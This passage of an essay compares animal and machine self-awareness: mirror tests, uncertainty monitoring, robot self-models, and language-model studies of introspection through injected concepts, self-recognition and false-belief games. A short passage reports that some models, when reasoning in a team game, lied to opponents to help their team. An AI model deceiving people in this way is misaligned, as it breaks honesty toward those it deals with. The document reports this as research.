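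Laurenzi and colleagues expect the aspects of the self that an animal has to vary less within a species than between species. Only about a third of the chimpanzees in Povinelli's large survey showed self-directed behaviour at a mirror, which seems to conflict with this. But a chimpanzee that ignores a mirror may not lack any aspect of the self, and the theory allows individuals to differ in degree, so it is hard to think of test results that would contradict it.

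### Does a theory that fits every profile explain any of them?

A theory that allows any combination of self-related abilities can describe the results for the macaque and the wrasse, but it doesn't explain them, because it would fit the opposite results equally well. Suppose a teacher explains Anna's good spelling and bad arithmetic by saying that ability has nine dimensions and every child has her own mix. He may be right, but he would have said the same if she had been good at arithmetic and bad at spelling.

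Its defenders can reply that they are offering a way to organise evidence. Khvatov describes his model as mainly a framework for comparing species and generating research, and Birch and colleagues hope that their dimensions will help to coordinate research. This is a fair reply, because a framework can be useful without explaining the evidence it organises. But anyone who accepts it can't also say that the framework explains why macaques fail the mirror test.

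Another reply is that an animal's way of life should predict its profile. Khvatov expects different species to develop different components according to what they need, as do Laurenzi and colleagues. To test this, researchers would need to make their predictions before seeing the results. For example, they might predict that animals that hunt in burrows will judge gaps better than close relatives that hunt in the open, but will be no better at monitoring their uncertainty. If researchers look for an explanation only afterwards, they can nearly always find something in an animal's life that seems to fit.

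Khvatov gives the most specific reply, because he says what would challenge his model. He proposes five modules, each of which uses some information about oneself to solve a particular kind of problem:

- body size, for fitting through spaces
- body weight, for choosing supports and getting out of the way
- agency, for telling what one's own actions have caused
- visual appearance, which includes mirror self-recognition
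- one's own signals, such as smells and calls.

He treats the modules' independence as a hypothesis and doesn't claim that each has its own place in the brain or works in isolation. He writes that several findings would challenge the model as a whole: scores on all the modules rise and fall together as one general factor, different tasks for the same module give conflicting results, the predicted dissociations don't replicate, and information about the animal itself explains nothing that ordinary motor control or learning doesn't.

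Khvatov joins these conditions with "and". If he meant that all of them had to hold, the model would be nearly impossible to refute. If all scores rose and fell together, scores on tasks for the same module would too, so the first two conditions can hardly both be true. It makes more sense to treat each condition as a separate problem for the model. A strong general factor would favour the one-capacity view. Disagreement between two tests of body size would suggest that the size module doesn't exist or that one test is bad. If ordinary flight control fully explained how bees turn sideways in narrow gaps, their behaviour would not be evidence for any module of self-representation.

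In Khvatov's model, the mark test and the shopping-cart task belong to different modules, so we would expect the near-zero correlation in the three-country study of infants, but not the moderate link that Moore and colleagues found. Khvatov could accommodate both results, because he expects modules to work together in some tasks. To make the model properly testable, he would need to say which modules should work together, and when.

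Khvatov's model also does little to explain the mismatch between macaques and wrasses. He counts metacognition and mental-state attribution as modules only when they directly represent the animal's own body, actions, agency or identity. A monkey that declines a memory test is monitoring its memory, which is none of these. Even a perfect double dissociation between mirror self-recognition and uncertainty monitoring would therefore not clearly support his model.

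The cluster view faces the same objection as these theories unless its supporters name a shared cause and predict what will happen when it changes. Results from the trained macaques make the ability to match felt and seen movements a promising candidate, but all the animals' known gains involved mirrors, so the results can't show that this ability links a wider cluster. If the training also made macaques better at noticing an imitator, but no better at an equally difficult puzzle, the cluster view would explain something that the idea of unrelated abilities could not.

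### When to add up the scores

De Waal wants a much larger battery of tests, including some that don't depend on vision. The existing alternatives to the mark test that he mentions include an experiment in which macaques distinguished a cursor they controlled from one that moved by itself. Birch and colleagues hope a standard battery will eventually rank species on each of their dimensions. What researchers should do with the results depends on which tests disagree.

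Suppose two tests are meant to measure whether dogs know their own size. In one, the dogs choose between holes in a wall, and in the other they choose between bars to crawl under. Each test gives similar results when repeated, and all the dogs can see the openings and want the food. If the dogs that do well on one test do no better than the others on the second, at least one test is measuring something other than general knowledge of body size. Reporting the two scores as a "profile" would hide this failure.

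A profile of separate scores is appropriate when tests of the same component agree with one another but tests of different components don't. If the two size tests agreed, and two different uncertainty tests agreed, but size and uncertainty scores were related only through general intelligence, there would be good reason to report size and uncertainty separately. One overall score would hide the difference between a dog that knows its size and a dog that knows when it is unsure.

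Adding up scores from different self-awareness tests makes sense if self-awareness is one capacity, because good and bad luck on individual tests will tend to cancel out. If it is a cluster, the total is a rough guide at best. Someone with four symptoms of flu is more likely to have it than someone with one, but a doctor can't tell from the number of symptoms whether the patient has a fever. If the abilities are unrelated, the total depends mainly on which tests the researchers chose.

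Suppose a hypothetical fish passes every test of visual self-recognition and fails every test of uncertainty, while a hypothetical monkey does the reverse. On a battery with one mirror test, two photograph tests and one uncertainty test, the fish scores three and the monkey scores one. If researchers replace the photograph tests with two more uncertainty tests, the monkey scores three and the fish scores one, so the ranking reverses even though neither animal has changed.

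A total score also weights strong and weak evidence equally. Khvatov rejects a single overall number and warns against using his battery as a checklist. He would grade the evidence for each component as strong, suggestive or insufficient, so the ferrets' near-perfect scores would be weaker evidence than they seem.

A simple total would also count missing tests as failures. The cleaner wrasse, which has not been tested for uncertainty, would get the same zero as an animal that failed the test. In a profile, researchers can leave that entry blank.

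## Which components of self-awareness do language models and robots show?

Machines too have been tested for only some components of self-awareness. Engineers have built robots that learn the shape of their own bodies, and a few that pass versions of the mirror test, but nobody has tested whether those robots can detect their own uncertainty. Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, have no bodies, so researchers have instead tested whether they can judge their own answers, notice changes to their internal states, recognise their own writing and keep track of what others believe.

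### Robots that learn their own bodies

Engineers usually give a robot a description of its body, including the length of each part and the position of each joint. Since the 2000s, the roboticist Hod Lipson's group has worked on machines that learn this for themselves. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) describes a 2006 experiment in which Bongard, Zykov and Lipson had a four-legged machine try out movements and compare the results with a simulator's predictions for various possible bodies. The machine searched for the body that best explained its sensor readings.

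The group later began using cameras, in work such as *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021). Most methods of that period relied on several depth cameras, which measure distance, but *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) used ordinary two-dimensional video. The program learns to predict whether the robot's body would fill a given point in space if its joints were in given positions. It learns by comparing its predictions with the video, so nobody has to label the images. If the robot then has to reach past a cup, the program can work out which points the arm would fill along each path and reject any path that runs through the cup.

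A robot's model of its own body can match camera images and still get the body's size wrong, because an arm that is twice as long and twice as far away looks the same to a single camera. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, combined images from several angles with a few direct measurements of where the end of the arm was. On a real arm with six joints, their model predicted the position of the end with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 millimetres for a calibrated model based on the arm's design. In simulation, the same method allowed a four-legged robot to walk. To reach for things, the real arm still needed feedback from external markers as well as its self-model.

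These robots have bodily self-awareness in the sense used so far, because they take their own size and position into account when they move. The main doubt about bumblebees and ferrets is that they may only be following well-adjusted rules for movement. That doubt does not apply to the robots, because anyone can inspect their programs and find a representation of the body. But few people would conclude that a robot is aware of its body as its own, which is what DeGrazia requires. So even proof that a ferret represents its own width would not show that it is aware of having a body.

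### Robots at the mirror

*BrainCog* (2022) describes an experiment in which three identical robots stood in front of a mirror and moved their arms at random at the same time. Each had to work out which reflection was its own. During training, each robot learned how the angle of its arm related to the angle it saw in the mirror. In the test, it predicted how its reflection should move and chose the reflection that best matched its prediction.

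Suppose a robot moves its arm to 20, 70 and 40 degrees. One reflection shows 22, 69 and 41 degrees, and another shows 60, 15 and 80. The average error is just over 1 degree for the first reflection and 45 degrees for the second, so the robot picks the first. As described, its program contains:

- a learned link between the felt and seen angles of its arm
- a prediction of what its reflection will do
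- a rule for choosing the closest match.

The system has no knowledge of its own face, no way to notice a mark, and no measure of how sure it is. It also never has to discover that one of the figures is itself, because the engineers built that assumption (in Boyle's terms, the "that's me") into the task.

Another robot comes closer to the standard mark test. In *Robot in the mirror* (2020), researchers taught the small humanoid robot Nao what its face normally looks like. Its program treats any difference from that appearance as a possible mark, which gives the robot a place to reach for. But the robot can't tell whose face it is seeing just from knowing what the face should look like.

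The blue robots show that matching felt and seen movements, as in Mitchell's account, is enough to pick out one's own reflection, but they can't show that chimpanzees do it this way. *MirrorBench* (2026) fairly criticizes earlier robot studies because engineers simplified the test or gave the robots strong prior knowledge. It sets mirror tasks for models that process both images and text, and at the higher levels the models have to succeed without being told what they need to know.

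### What could count as a language model's body?

A language model that only exchanges text has no size or weight to take into account, so its profile should list bodily self-awareness as "not applicable" rather than "failed". If the model writes that its feet hurt, it is probably repeating the kind of thing people write.

Asking about bodily self-awareness makes more sense when a model controls something, because its body could then be whatever moves reliably when it sends a command. In *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (2025), simulated agents must work out which objects in a room are their own bodies. Four of the tasks add a mirror, and the agents must identify both their bodies and the reflections. A language model controlling such an agent could take the same test, and could fail it even if it wrote fluently about having a body.

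### Does a model know when it is likely to be wrong?

Language models learn from human writing, including people's descriptions of their own thoughts and feelings, so a model can describe itself convincingly whether or not the description matches anything inside it. To avoid this problem, Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, ignored what models said about themselves and adapted the experiments in which animals decline hard tests.

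In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model and a teammate try to get as many right answers as possible between them. The model can answer each question itself or delegate it to the teammate, whose record it has seen. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong. A model could also do this by delegating questions that look hard for anyone, so he controlled for features such as a question's topic and length and, for some models, their own estimates of how many educated people would know the answer.

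Many models still did slightly better than chance after these adjustments. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between having been right before and choosing to answer was never higher than 0.3, so it accounted for at most 9% of the remaining variation. Correctness is a crude measure of confidence, though, because a model can be confident and wrong. When Ackerman instead used the probabilities the model had assigned to the possible answers, the best correlation was nearly 0.5, or about 25% of the variation.

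Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team beat the better of its two players working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Models also misread the questions. Several passed on more of the questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on these.

The response-competition objection to the monkey experiments also applies here, because a model might delegate whenever it has no strong tendency toward any one answer. Ackerman found that models could still succeed when they only had to choose between answering and delegating, without giving an answer. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since a model could still work out possible answers before choosing.

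In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has already answered, is told that its answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. It can't see its earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. As a control, Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. After accounting for this control, even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Only three models, all from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini), succeeded on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that he could not explain by random guessing, implausible choices or added noise.

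OpenAI's models did not stand out in the same way in the Delegate Game, where they nearly always preferred to answer for themselves. Ackerman concludes that judging one's confidence and predicting one's answer are separate skills in these models. They may be, but a model might also know that it is unsure and still be unwilling to delegate. GPT-5, which rarely deferred to a teammate, seems to be an example. Similarly, a capuchin that avoids the "uncertain" icon may still know that it is unsure.

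### Can a model notice a thought that someone else put there?

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, changed a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed (Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025). As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations when someone asked the model about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

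The injection makes the model more likely to write "bread", so Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "on hard mode" because nothing in Claude's training had prepared it for the task.

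Two research groups have since found similar results in models that anyone can download and examine. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large models. The percentages for these models come from the best-performing layers and exclude garbled answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mostly covers a smaller model, Gemma 3, at different stages of training.

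| Model | Source | Noticed | Noticed and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with refusals suppressed | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
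| The same, before chat training | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | about 40% | – | 42.3% |

The false-alarm rates are impressive, but some of the samples are small. A model that gave false alarms 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of giving none in 30 trials (0.91³⁰).

The large models often detected an injection without correctly identifying the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual but mostly guess what it is. This resembles the memory flag that Hampton suggested for monkeys.

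The models also agreed to implausible suggestions. With one setting, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and it said yes in 16.3% of trials when researchers asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. With many settings, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. With others, it reported its own injections more often than anything else, so the effect does not seem to be just a tendency to say yes. Such a tendency may explain the effect in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made an eight-billion-parameter Llama model lean towards "yes" even when asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

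*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more serious objection. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an injection was also unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing anything odd. The researchers added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. The models that had done well at detecting injections often reported injected thoughts on these trials too. I would not count this as a failure, because such a prompt also changes a model's internal activity, and the models could give only two answers. But when the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, the models still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart.

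Even a model that could tell them apart might not be monitoring itself in a strong sense. A car's warning light comes on when oil pressure falls, but nobody thinks the car is aware of its engine. Singh and colleagues argue that a simple rule could likewise report an injection whenever activations grew too large. They compare this to the dispute over whether animals that decline hard tests are aware of their uncertainty.

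*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides some evidence that, in Gemma, one group of features responds to injected patterns and suppresses another group that would otherwise make the model deny detecting them. Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers. This mechanism is more complicated than a general tendency to say yes, but it could still signal a change without self-awareness, as a warning light does.

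Some failures on these tests are probably false negatives. Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests and often to deny having thoughts, and suppressing refusals made Gemma about six times as likely to detect injections. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that a concept had been injected into its earlier context. When the model was first given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Testing the model in its usual state would have missed this ability, much as a test with blue marks would have missed the wrasse's.

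Better prompting doesn't always get models to report their internal states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pattern for pain that changed how models behaved and was still detectable in their activations when they answered. The models could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of pain than the controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. An internal state can therefore influence what a model does without the model reporting it.

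### Does a model know anything about itself that others can't?

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. For example, you can tell that you are hungry in a way that nobody else can (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026). If a model has such access, it should describe its own states better than another model with the same evidence could.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models can consult their own preferences about grammar. A model might give "the cats sleep" a higher probability than "the cats sleeps", which shows a preference without the model being asked. The researchers then asked 21 models which sentences were better English. If a model can consult its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model,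 such as a copy trained from a different random start. After allowing for how similar the models were, the researchers found no such advantage. The models were good at judging grammar, so misunderstanding the questions does not explain the result.

Another experiment concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Comşa and Shanahan argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) that a model introspects, in a "lightweight" sense, if it correctly infers its temperature from a sentence it has just written. Song, Lederman and colleagues object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that this is like waking up, reading a thermometer someone else used on you, and concluding that you have a fever.

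Researchers asked four models to write sentences at different sampling temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperatures no better than chance, and no better than other models that read the same sentences.

This shows how a model can seem to introspect when it is only reading its own output. It is weaker evidence about introspection in general, because models have no direct access to their temperature setting. People can feel hunger but not their blood pressure, and that doesn't mean they can't introspect. The grammar result is stronger evidence, because the preferences were in the models themselves.

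Some older evidence supports the opposite view. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. But the advantage disappeared when the answers were long or when the models had to predict whether they would give in to a user's opinion. The trained models also did not clearly improve on other tests of self-knowledge.

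The negative results are compatible with Lindsey's, because a model could detect a large disturbance in its activations without having introspective access to its ordinary preferences. If so, its introspection would be least useful when no one has altered its activations.

### Recognising its own writing

Most language models have no closer equivalent to a visible appearance than their writing. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews several studies in which models recognised text they had written. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that some models could recognise their own summaries without special training. Ackerman and colleagues found that the chat version of a small Llama 3 model succeeded on a range of such tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly. They also found a pattern in the chat model's activations that they could use to make it claim or deny having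 written a text.

Models did much worse in *Know Thyself?* (2025), which asked ten of them whether they had written various texts. Most scored below 90%, the accuracy a model would get by always answering no, because each model had written a tenth of the texts. When the models had to name which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than the 10% expected by chance.

The studies tested different abilities. A model may be able to tell its own summary from a human one because the human one is unfamiliar, yet be unable to tell its summary from another model's. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) separated models' summaries from human ones using the models' activations, even when the texts were very short. But this result does not show that a model can report the difference, and it does not involve telling one model from another.

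A model that always recognised its own writing might only be recognising a familiar style. Wrasses in the photograph experiments might likewise have been recognising only a familiar image. The marked photographs helped address this possibility because the fish responded to them by acting on its own body.

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing self-recognition. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually said the word was an accident. But it was more likely to accept the word as intended if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the point where the word appeared. The text was the same in both cases, so style cannot explain the difference. Claude seems to have used a trace of its earlier processing, which is better evidence of self-recognition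 than spotting a familiar style. However, the trace might show only that the word fitted what came before.

### Other minds, and the model's own ignorance

Language models now do very well on the standard false-belief test, in which Sally doesn't know that someone has moved her marble. GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks in one study (Kosinski, 2024). *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reports an average of 99.7% for six later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, that had to answer without writing out their reasoning first.

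Such scores can be misleading because the test and many stories like it are probably in the models' training data. Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories that should not have mattered made the models of the time do much worse. Shapira and colleagues found in 2024 that performance also broke down on deliberately difficult versions. Both studies are too old to show how newer models would handle the same changes.

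Ackerman's main experiment is better evidence about newer models, because he designed a game that they were unlikely to have seen. Players enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. The model learns which player will have to name the contents of a container, and can then tell someone what is inside, ask someone, or pass. It loses half a point for telling or asking, so it should tell a teammate only if the teammate is wrong, and ask only if it does not know the answer.

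Models released before mid-2025 did no better than chance without written reasoning. More recent models did about as well as people at judging whether a teammate knew what was in the container. These newer models did worse when Ackerman added more changes to what the players knew, but adding irrelevant events made little difference. This suggests they were tracking what the players knew rather than reacting to the length of the story.

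The models still had trouble using the information they had. In the part of the game most like the Sally test, a group of the more successful models averaged 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player believed, the average rose to 97.4%. The question's format can therefore affect scores almost as much as the ability the test is meant to measure.

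The models did worst when they had to judge their own knowledge. In the self-knowledge task, a model's character might see a stapler go into a bag and then leave the room while other players stay behind. Someone could have replaced the stapler, so the model should ask what is in the bag. Without written reasoning, no model did this notably better than chance. When asked directly, the six models were right about a teammate's knowledge 95.0% of the time, but about their own only 61.5% of the time. Success on the self-knowledge task did not correlate with success on any other task. When models could write out their reasoning, some did as well as people.

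This is the reverse of what Gallup's theory would predict, since he thought that animals use knowledge of their own minds to understand others. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the story describes what happened while a mistaken teammate was away, but leaves out what happens while the model's own character is out of the room. The model therefore has to infer that something might have changed. A better test would have both characters leave, then ask the model whether the teammate can be sure what is in the bag. If models got that right and still misjudged their own knowledge, the problem would clearly be specific to self-knowledge. The ten people Ackerman tested did about equally well on all the tasks, so the extra inference is easy for humans, but it might not be for a model.

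The self-knowledge task is the closest of these tests to social self-awareness, because a model has to treat itself as one player among several with the same limits. Models that reasoned about their character as "I" tended to do better than those that wrote "you", although models that used "I" heavily sometimes kept claiming to know the answer. Some models that wrote out their reasoning lied to opponents when it helped their team. This suggests that they took account of what opponents believed, but not that they considered how they themselves appeared.

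### From animals to machines

If further experiments confirm that a macaque can monitor its memory without being able to recognise itself, then a machine could in principle also have metacognition without self-recognition. This would not show that any machine has either.

The blue robots show that a machine could pass one test of self-awareness and fail the rest, since they can pick out their reflections and were not built to do anything else. It is less clear whether they have a component of self-awareness or only a way of passing the test. The trained macaques used mirrors to inspect parts of their bodies that nobody had taught them to look at. If a robot used its reflection to find out why its arm had jammed, without being programmed to, we would have better reason to say that it treats the reflection as an image of its own body.

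Unlike animals, language models have learned from many written descriptions of people being unsure, remembering things and noticing their own thoughts. This makes it easier for a model to pass a verbal test without having the ability it tests. Later training can make it easier to fail a test despite having the ability, because a model that has learned to deny having thoughts may deny noticing them. Games like Ackerman's reduce both problems but don't remove them, because human writing also contains clues about which questions people find hard, and training can make a model reluctant to delegate.

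It is also less clear whose self-awareness the tests measure in a language model than in a macaque. Lindsey told Axios that people who talk to a language model are talking to "a character that the model is playing". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma detected injections most reliably when it answered as its usual assistant. When the researchers turned the conversation into a story or gave the speakers names, it reported injections that had not happened. One network could therefore have a different self-awareness profile for each character it plays.

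The other important difference is that engineers can give a robot an ability without whatever produces it in animals. The cluster view holds that abilities go together in animals because they share causes, as the symptoms of flu do, so finding one ability in an animal is some evidence of the others. If a robot's ability does not come from those shared causes, finding it is no reason to expect the others.

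Language models might have their own clusters of abilities, because one stage of training can change several at once. The open model OLMo could tell injections from normal trials only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The small Llama 3 model also recognised its own writing much better after chat training. The same kind of training might have produced both abilities, or it might only have made the models better at answering questions.

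Other results suggest separate causes. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two of Lindsey's introspective tasks were most sensitive to changes in the same layer, but judging whether an inserted word was intended depended on an earlier layer. Opus 4.1 was among the best Claude models at noticing injected concepts, but did poorly in the Delegate Game. This may be a dissociation within a single model, but Ackerman suggests that the model's internal confidence might just be a poor guide to whether it is right.

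Researchers can test whether self-related abilities share a cause much more easily in open models than in monkeys. They could switch off the features that Gemma uses to detect injected thoughts, then measure how well it plays the Delegate Game and recognises its own writing, with an unrelated puzzle as a control. If all three abilities got worse but the puzzle scores did not, the abilities would probably share a cause. If only detection got worse, Gemma's ability to detect injected thoughts would be little reason to trust it to detect its own errors.
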